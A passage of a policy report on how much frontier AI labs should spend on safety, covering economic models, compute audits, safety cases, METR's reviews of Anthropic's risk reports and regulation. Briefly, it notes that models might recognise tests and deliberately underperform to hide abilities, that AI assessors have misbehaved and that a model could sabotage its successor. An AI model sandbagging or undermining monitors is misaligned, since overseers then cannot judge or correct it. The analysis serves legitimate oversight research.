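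The 25% is a share of all compute, while the one-third is a share of research budgets. To make them comparable, the table uses the earlier estimate that about 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and internal use, and assumes that the research budget is spent entirely on compute.

| | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety work, estimated | 4% | 6% |
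| AI Futures Project, starting level | 5% | 8% |
| Bengio and colleagues | 22% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project, later level | 25% | 83% |

The starting level is close to what Anthropic already seems to do, although it doesn't publish all its safety code. The later level is similar to the one-third proposal as a share of all compute, but it would change a lab far more because it comes with the 70% minimum for customers. That minimum, rather than the safety share, would cause most of the slowdown in capability research.

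### What society would pay to avoid a catastrophe

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks how much a whole society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones begins with Covid-19. Americans responded to a mortality risk of about 0.3% by cutting back their economic activity so sharply that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the mortality risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high.

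The comparison shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size. As Jones acknowledges, it doesn't show that 4% was the right amount. A lockdown is also very different from a research programme.

Jones then turns to the value of a statistical life, the American counterpart of HSE's value for preventing a fatality. American agencies use about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to roughly 5 to 10% of income a year. This would be a sensible price only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones adds a term for how well the spending works:

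$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here *s* is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the probability of extinction. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If that life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, *V* is about 180. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers it plausible that *η* is at least 0.01. With *η* at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

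The full model replaces the guess about *η* with a curve on which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. Jones places no value on future generations, so the results depend only on people who are already alive:

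| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP achieves a fifth of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more present-day population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In another 33% it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

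### A problem with the arithmetic

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. In the baseline, society spends 15.8% of income for ten years, which is about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 per person. This spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix two units of time. Its equations calculate the fall in risk from all ten years of spending but count only one year of that spending as a cost. If the cost also covers ten years, the best share in the baseline is zero, and the rough estimate of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year.

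A 10% risk, rather than a 1% risk, then justifies spending 15.8%, and a 5% risk justifies 8.3%. Neither risk is an extreme assumption in this field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. So the model can still support very large spending, but only for someone who accepts risks of that size and thinks money would reduce them. On the baseline assumptions, a 1% risk no longer justifies such spending.

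Growiec and Prettner (2025) found in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on assumptions close to the lowest estimates among AI experts. This figure assumes that paying would make a good outcome certain. They contrast it with an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". They may be right, but a share of publications can't be compared with a share of consumption, and the conclusion also depends on how much safety the money would buy.

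### Why a share of GDP is not a lab's budget

One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. That is roughly nine times Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, so no lab could pay it. An assessor also cannot apply the 1% to a lab's revenue instead. Jones's calculation uses GDP because it measures what the people at risk could afford to give up. A lab's revenue measures what its customers pay, which has no fixed relation to the danger its models pose. A small lab with a very dangerous model might need to spend several times its revenue, or else not run the model.

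Much of the national sum might also go on things no lab would buy, such as government inspectors or vaccine stockpiles. Jones doesn't divide the sum between governments and companies. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, because each lab's decisions put everyone else at risk.

Jones also assumes that someone will develop the technology in any case. The model leaves out a lab's option to slow down.

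### Gan's model of one lab

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a single lab that can slow down in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The model divides the lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so more compute for safety leaves less for the other two. At "full speed", capability research gets 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%.

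The model covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because the lab's compute doubles every six months and better AI systems do research faster. Halving capability research would delay the end by only about four months, because the slower lab would have more compute when it reached each later stage.

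Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge. If *s* is the safety share, the stock grows each month by

$$0.086 \times \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}\right)$$

Half of the lab's learning at full speed comes from studying the models it has already released, which takes no dedicated compute. The other half depends on safety compute and has diminishing returns, so the lab must quadruple that compute to double this part of its learning.

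The knowledge then reduces the hazard, which is the chance each month that people permanently lose control of AI:

$$\text{hazard} = (\text{state risk} + \text{step risk} \times \text{speed}) \times e^{-\text{knowledge}}$$

State risk comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step risk comes from training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows. Slowing development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability, but it also lengthens exposure at each level. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the probability of a catastrophe, which Gan sets at 75% if development runs at full speed.

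The last part of the model limits how much customers may lose. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so each unit of compute taken from customers reduces that value by more than the one before. In the main case, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. Their share of compute can then fall from 45% to 35.2%. With capability research unchanged at 50%, that leaves 14.8% for safety.

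Nearly tripling the safety share makes knowledge grow 36% faster. By the end of the 18 months, the hazard is about 43% lower than it would have been at full speed. The reduction is smaller earlier, and over the whole period the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

The 14.8% is therefore the most that customers can fund under a particular limit. Gan did not derive it from an acceptable level of risk, and a looser limit gives a different share:

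| Value customers may lose | Constant safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 75.0% |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 40.9% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 31.2% |

Someone still has to decide how much customers should give up. Few people would accept a 57.7% chance of losing control of AI, so in this scenario a lab that spent 14.8% would still be spending too little by almost any standard.

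### Spending early

The lab does better if it spends more on safety at the start. Gan tested a plan that gives safety 25.8% of compute until the lab is 30% of the way to the final level of ability, and 5% after that. Customers lose the same total value as before, but the probability of a catastrophe falls to 52.1%. A twelve-stage plan that starts with more than a third of compute on safety and drops to 5% by the halfway point lowers the probability to 51.0%.

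Early knowledge is worth more because it protects the lab at every later level. Customers also lose less when a share of compute is taken away early, because the lab has less compute and weaker models then. The early period is long because progress is slow at first. The lab needs about 12 of the 18 months to get 30% of the way and 15 months to get halfway.

Gan's plan may be compatible with the AI Futures Project's, which would start at 5% and go up, although the two seem to conflict. The group's 5% is a trial that the government could run today, whereas Gan's period begins with the automation of research. A government could test the rules at 5% now and require 25% when research is automated.

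The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project most wants extra time late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety work achieves the same amount however capable the models are. In Gan's formula, spending late could be better only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. The result also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, and that learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount.

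### Where the 75 percent comes from

All of these probabilities come from one scenario. The 75% is from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which the group assumes, "for the sake of example", a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and about 40% under strict regulation. Gan states clearly that the 75% is not an estimate of the real danger from AI.

Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be for such a pause to reduce the risk that far. This gives the 0.086 in the formula for knowledge. Because the model's estimate of how much safety research helps is derived from a forecasting group's guess, Gan's results are not independent evidence for the AI Futures Project's proposals, even if they seem to support them.

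Gan also ran the model assuming a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The twelve-stage plan then cuts the risk to 13.8%. The pattern is similar, but the absolute reduction is about 11 percentage points instead of 24.

### Who should give up the compute

A lab that refuses to spend more on safety can argue that its customers would suffer. Gan compared two sources for the extra compute, customers and capability research. Customers lose something either way. Taking compute from research delays better models, and it also delays the point at which the lab no longer needs its research compute and can use it to serve customers. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days.

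Where the compute should come from depends on how much of all compute customers could use once the period ends. In the main case, if they could use more than 63.5%, delay would harm them a lot, so it is better to take the compute from them now. If they could use less, capability research should contribute too.

The answer also depends on the share of its spending that the lab already devotes to capability research. If that share is very large, giving up one more percentage point loses the lab little time. In Gan's model, once the share exceeds 64%, research is the better place to take the point from, no matter how much customers could use later.

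Anthropic's prospectus shows that serving paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62% and 73% for other uses. Since 73% is above 64%, Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research rather than by taking compute from customers it already has too little capacity to serve.

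The evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 73% and 64% suggests, because the 73% includes free users and safety research itself. By the estimates given earlier, free access may have taken up to 7% of Anthropic's compute spending, and safety about 4%. Without them, the share could be as low as 62%, and Gan concedes that the true figure may be below the 64% threshold. The threshold also depends on how much customers would miss lost compute. If they would miss it less than the square root implies, a lab would lose less by taking compute from them than from elsewhere, even if it could not use the freed compute to serve them later.

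Gan's calculation can still help an assessor. It shows that "our customers would lose out" is not a sufficient defence, because a lab that spends most of its compute on research could take compute for safety from there instead.

### Why racing labs choose too little safety

Gan's regulator wants to minimise the danger, but a lab with rivals has other motives. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what such a lab would choose. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

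An invented race between two labs shows the problem. The winner gets $100 billion, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing:

| | Chance of catastrophe | Careful lab expects | Fast lab expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful, equal chances | 10% | $45 billion | – |
| One careful, one fast (fast lab wins 80% of the time) | 20% | $16 billion | $64 billion |
| Both fast, equal chances | 30% | – | $35 billion |

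A lab gains by being fast whether its rival is careful ($64 billion rather than $45 billion) or fast ($35 billion rather than $16 billion). Both labs therefore choose speed without miscalculating, and end up with $35 billion each, though they would have had $45 billion each and a third of the danger if both had been careful.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when more firms race to build AGI, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Beyond a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

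*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of a similar race, calls the same reasoning the "cancellation effect". Suppose a lab believes that a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion and is equally likely whichever lab deploys first. Its expected loss is then the same whether or not it deploys first, so the loss cancels out of its decision, however large it is, and only the prize is left to compare. The paper examines two remedies. Making a lab liable for deploying an unsafe system adds a cost specific to that lab, which doesn't cancel out. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first.

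In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always speeds up development. If there are few firms, they spend enough of the extra on safety to make AGI less dangerous when it arrives, but if there are many, AGI becomes more dangerous. An assessor therefore can't assume that a lab will become safer as it grows richer.

A minimum safety share may not be enough either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled three competing labs in the same takeoff scenario. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowered the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research, chosen to suit the labs' joint interests, lengthened the scenario from 18 months to 69 and lowered the probability to 4.1%. The exact figures depend on the same borrowed judgments and on the assumption that racing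 labs choose to put half their compute into capability research. But they illustrate that a lab can meet a generous safety share and still move too fast for safety research to keep up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a related conclusion with two firms and a safe level of ability that rises steadily over time. The firms could still race past the safe level even when safety progress was almost as fast as they could develop their models.

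The models differ on how much one cautious lab can slow its competitors. In the University of Chicago model, competitors should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to safety. In Gan's model, they slow down only partly, and with a different kind of prize they might not reinforce the firm's restraint at all. These results bear on Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, but neither model includes data on how real labs respond to one another.

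### How much risk does safety research remove?

The main objection to all these numbers is that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, so every spending figure calculated from a model depends on an assumption about that effect. The research line of the invented AI budget was so uncertain for the same reason.

Jones's results are very sensitive to the assumed effectiveness of spending. If spending were five times less effective than in the baseline, the best budget would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero, even with the paper's original arithmetic. This is because the first dollar would remove less than a dollar of expected loss, as in the Gordon-Loeb example.

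Jones responds by varying the assumption across the ten million runs, so that spending a year's GDP achieves anywhere from 0% to 99% of the possible reduction. The recommended spending is still substantial in most runs. This is better than relying on one guess, but Jones treats every value in that range as equally likely. Someone who thinks safety research is probably ineffective would draw most values from the bottom of the range, and the recommended spending would be zero far more often. Correcting the arithmetic would also produce more zeros.

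Gan tested the objection more directly, by changing the productivity of safety research and leaving the underlying danger of the models the same. The lab spends a constant 14.5% on safety:

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe at full speed | With 14.5% on safety | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% | 1.2 |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 5.2 |
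| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 17.0 |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% | 20.4 |

The probability at full speed changes too, because the productivity of safety research also affects how much the lab's ordinary 5% achieves. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumed, nearly tripling the amount of research barely reduces the danger.

Gan replies that a regulator can still choose a sensible rule before knowing the answer. In ten of the 13 versions of the technology Gan tried, the rule chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best available rule of the same kind. This result is useful but narrower than the objection, because the regulator in the model has already decided how much customers may lose and only looks for the allocation that removes the most risk within that limit. In the main case, the regulator spends the whole allowance on safety whether that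 removes 17 percentage points of risk or one, so the model can't show whether the allowance was worth spending.

The other three versions are harder to plan for because some of the safety work in them also makes the models more capable. In those versions, a rule chosen in advance could leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the best rule would. Gan concludes that finding out whether safety work has this side effect is more useful than finding out whether it is weak. That conclusion also takes the spending limit as given.

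The people who proposed shares without a model have simpler replies. Bengio and colleagues admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, but argue that more research may well make progress because few people have worked on many of these problems. This is a good reason to expect the next researcher to be useful, but not a reason to stop at a third. The AI Futures Project would raise the minimum only if the first 5% seems to produce results. That is probably the most practical answer, although the group doesn't explain how anyone would recognise safety progress well enough to decide.

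The objection applies least to the race models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues need to assume only that safety work reduces the danger to some extent and that time spent on it slows a firm down. They don't need to know how much safety would be enough to conclude that competing firms choose too little. But because their model doesn't estimate that amount, it can't give an assessor a spending share to apply.

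Gan lists the measurements needed to test the model: how much compute goes to research, how much customers use, how much sits idle, how fast capabilities advance, and how quickly particular kinds of safety work reduce the assessed hazard. Labs could report most of these from their own records and test results. Measuring how quickly safety work reduces the hazard would require assessing the hazard before and after the work, and counting the papers or tests it produced would not be a substitute.

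## Auditing the figures and judging the risk that remains

The most detailed figures on AI labs' safety work come from the labs themselves, so anyone who wants to rely on them needs an audit. An auditor can examine inputs, by checking whether a lab used its staff, money and compute as it reported, or results, by judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable regardless of what the lab spent.

### Keeping accounts of compute

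In November 2026, Larsen and Dean described how a lab could keep compute accounts that an outsider could check. The lab first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the hours of chip time used, the type of chip and who started the job. Entries for research jobs also point to the code, the data and any AI agents the job launched. Entries for customers' use of a model record whether the company later trains on the results.

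The lab then converts the hours into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it makes models more powerful at all, even if it also makes them safer. This is stricter than the rule Anthropic used for its own estimates. After adding an estimate of idle chips, the lab has a complete account. Their example looks like this:

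| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, with no later use in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with later use in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% |
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The lab would publish this split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that a third-party auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The auditor would verify the whole disclosure.

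The random sample takes little effort and is a fairly powerful check. If a tenth of the compute under "other R&D" went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the share were only 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description.

A firm can record work under the wrong heading, by mistake or on purpose. Larsen and Dean do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would be under great pressure to get around it. They estimate that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

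Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on what the auditor wants to verify. Larsen and Dean want to verify that a lab has cut its capability research, in their example from 66% of compute to 20%. An error of six percentage points is too small to obscure that change. But the whole line for other R&D, where most safety research would appear, is only 4% of compute. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, an auditor could confirm that a lab had slowed down and still not know whether it did any safety research. An error of 6% of each line would not cause this problem.

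The sorting also relies partly on AI, which may not sort the jobs neutrally. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that, according to the company's share filing, AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved. An auditor would therefore want people to re-sort a sample of the jobs.

### Publishing the work as a way to enforce it

Most of the difficulty comes from deciding which research counts as safety. The AI Futures Project attaches a publication rule to its required safety share. This rule avoids that decision because an auditor needs to check only that the work is public.

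Stricter publication rules make the requirement easier to enforce, but they may make the research less useful. Safety researchers learn most about a lab's best models by working with the code and algorithms behind them, which are what the lab least wants its rivals to see. A lab that had to publish everything might keep its production code out of the experiments, leaving researchers to study systems that matter less.

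The group's compromise would require labs to publish all results, and all code except what is exempted in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask a third-party auditor to approve further redactions. The auditor would see the full records and ensure that any advance in capability became public. This brings back some of the judgment that publication was meant to remove, but only for disputed cases.

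Misuse risk is an obstacle alongside commercial secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. A lab can publish a new method for studying a model's inner workings with little danger, but publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is riskier. The publication rule therefore suits alignment research better than it suits security or misuse testing.

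The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative it considers competitive. A lab would keep its safety research private. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the lab would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The government would adjust the required share based on that estimate. The auditors would need more skill, but the researchers could work on the real systems.

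Neither arrangement shows that the research is any good, since a lab could fully meet the requirement by publishing a large amount of careful but useless work.

### Safety cases

An auditor who wants to assess results can start with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. British operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms have to produce one. The operator must show that the system is safe enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

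Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure. Its section on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic had not released. The argument rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained these ones, and tests of their behaviour. Later claims concern whether safeguards would stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. The section then lists ways the argument could be wrong.

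Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. Its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), had put the risk from the models of summer 2025 slightly lower, at "very low, but not fully negligible".

A simplified calculation shows how the parts of such an argument fit together. A catastrophe requires that the model is misaligned, that it is capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the safeguards fail:

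$$\text{risk} = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With invented numbers:

| | Today's model | More capable successor | Successor with far better safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Capable of a catastrophe | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| Safeguards fail | 50% | 50% | 1.25% |
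| Risk | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

Today's model is fairly safe, even though its safeguards work only half the time, because it probably couldn't cause a catastrophe if it tried. With the same safeguards, its successor is forty times as dangerous. To return to the original risk, the lab has to make the safeguards forty times less likely to fail. In practice it may be harder than that, since a model clever enough to cause a catastrophe is probably also better at getting past the safeguards.

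### METR's October review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments on the draft led to small changes, mostly in wording, and did not alter the conclusions.

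Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That put Anthropic in the first column of the table.

They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism is more serious, because a low rating is weak evidence if the methods would probably have produced it even when the risk was high. Suppose the methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk was low and 80% of the time when it was high. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would be only 54% confident of low risk after reading the rating.

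METR's agreement depends heavily on judging correctly what the models can do, which is harder if they recognise tests. Anthropic concedes in its report that they could then deliberately underperform, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If a model hid a dangerous ability, the safety case would lose the support that METR thinks matters most. A lab can gather other evidence, such as what a model achieves in months of ordinary work, but a model could hide abilities there too.

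Examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but the public still saw a more reassuring account than the reviewers did.

METR had already judged a company's conclusion separately from the company's evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were crude, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed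 because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

So Anthropic's reviewers twice accepted its conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. This complicates an assessment of its spending because, although the residual risk may have been acceptable both times, the work meant to show this fell short, and that work is part of what a safety budget covers.

### More access for the auditors

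Five days before METR published the October review, Anthropic announced a change in how it works with evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

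The new terms address the limits of the October review more than its criticisms. Anthropic conceded part of the criticism about monitoring six days after the review, though in a share filing written for another purpose. According to IBTimes UK, the company acknowledged there that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

A separate METR project, which began before the new arrangement, gives some idea of what more access can reveal. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),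 which drew on the same assessment, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

Together with the October review, this is a reason to treat the "low" rating as temporary. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, and those abilities are growing twice as fast as before, the rating could be out of date before the next report.

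Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, responded publicly to the November work. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. That argument is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

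How far they should do so depends on METR's independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it free access to their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But the labs choose their own evaluators, and CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Because a lab can drop a reviewer, the reviewer has some reason to soften its criticism, though METR's wording in October suggests that it has resisted doing so.

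For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents they use internally. An auditor who examines four labs by the same method can notice when one lacks evidence that the others have.

### What laws and codes require

European rules come closest to a legal duty to spend enough. The European Commission published the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a lab can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing large-scale risks resources that are "appropriate" to those risks. The resources it names are staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

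The code contains no number, so a lab could claim that 2% of its compute was appropriate. But it ties resources to risk rather than to competitors' spending, which makes it more useful than an industry average for a firm without peers. A regulator could ask a lab to explain why the same security team was still appropriate after its models had become far more dangerous. The code also has signatories judge whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead with it, using criteria they write themselves.

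California's SB 53 has no comparable duty on resources. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the most duties on those with revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Neither law sets a minimum for safety staff, money or compute, or a maximum for residual risk.

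The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress not yet enacted by early December 2026, would put much of this framework into federal law. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill's first version also did not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level.

SB 53 could still help with audits of inputs, because it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. Larsen and Dean therefore suggest that labs put their compute accounts in that framework at first. They expect a chief executive who faced real liability for the figures to have them checked carefully inside the company. But the penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Larsen and Dean want the accounts to move as soon as possible into financial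 disclosures, or under a regulation with stronger penalties.

### A monthly ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project proposes a limit on residual risk, which these laws lack. The government would appoint several third-party assessors with employee-level access to every frontier lab. Each would estimate the probability that a lab's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every lab, and require each lab's average to stay below a ceiling. The group gives about 1% a month as an example.

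A ceiling on assessed risk rewards measures that a spending share doesn't. A lab that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, which takes no safety compute. It could also switch to a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. A lab with strong evidence that its models were safe could move faster.

The 1% comes from the scenario that Gan borrowed, in which strict regulation still leaves about a 40% chance of an AI takeover. Three labs at 1% a month each reach that total in about 17 months:

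$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 17} \approx 40\%$$

If slowing down stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%. The total therefore needs its own limit, or a lab could comply every month while the risk kept adding up.

The group acknowledges that the figure also reflects what it thinks the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China, not what anyone would consider safe. It contrasts its ceiling with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation rate, and the outcome would be far worse, so a lab could meet this ceiling and still be spending far too little.

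The ceiling's main weakness is that the risk estimates are subjective. Suppose three assessors put a lab's risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3% a month. With equal weights, the average is 1.2% and the lab fails. If the highest estimate gets half the weight of each of the others, the average is 0.84% and the lab passes. As with the two chemical plants, a clean record would do little to show which estimate is right, because even at 3% a month the lab would have a 69% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe.

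Labs would also press the assessors to say that their models were safe, and the AI Futures Project admits that it is hard to build an institution that resists such pressure. A hostile government could also abuse the system to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A compute limit is harder to abuse, because it is the same for every lab and a breach is easier to see. Assessors also may not be ready to produce the numerical estimates that a risk ceiling would require. The group notes that METR's report on the four labs does not include any.

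### Passing one audit and failing the other

A rule might require labs to devote at least 25% of their compute to safety and keep risk below 1% a month. One lab devotes 30% to safety and its accounts are accurate, but its models are so capable and so hard to control that assessors put the risk at 3%. It would pass an audit of inputs but fail an audit of results. Another lab devotes only 2% to safety, but its models are too weak to do much harm and its risk is 0.01%, so it would fail the audit of inputs and pass the audit of results.

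Only the result directly shows whether spending is adequate, so the first lab's spending is inadequate even if it looks generous. That lab should spend more, spend better, or stop using its most dangerous models. The second lab's spending is adequate for now. If METR is right about why the risk was low in July, Anthropic partly resembled the second lab, though it spent a larger share on safety.

An auditor of results would also give a lab credit for a delay that reduced the risk. Compute accounts would not show such a delay, just as they would not show Anthropic's postponed training run. In a reply included in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it also kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, until it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of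 several months by waiting.

Auditing inputs as well is useful because a low assessed risk may not last. A risk ceiling gives the second lab no reason to prepare for stronger models until its assessed risk begins to rise, and research on controlling them may take years. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a ceiling may not encourage enough long-term research for this reason. A required safety share would encourage it, provided the work was useful, because the lab would have to start before the danger arose.

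Each set of records is also more informative when read with the other. If a lab's safety share held steady for two years while its assessed risk doubled, the assessor would know that the same share no longer bought the same protection. If both the share and the assessed risk fell, the lab might have found cheaper methods or stopped releasing more capable models. The capability line in its accounts would help the assessor tell which.

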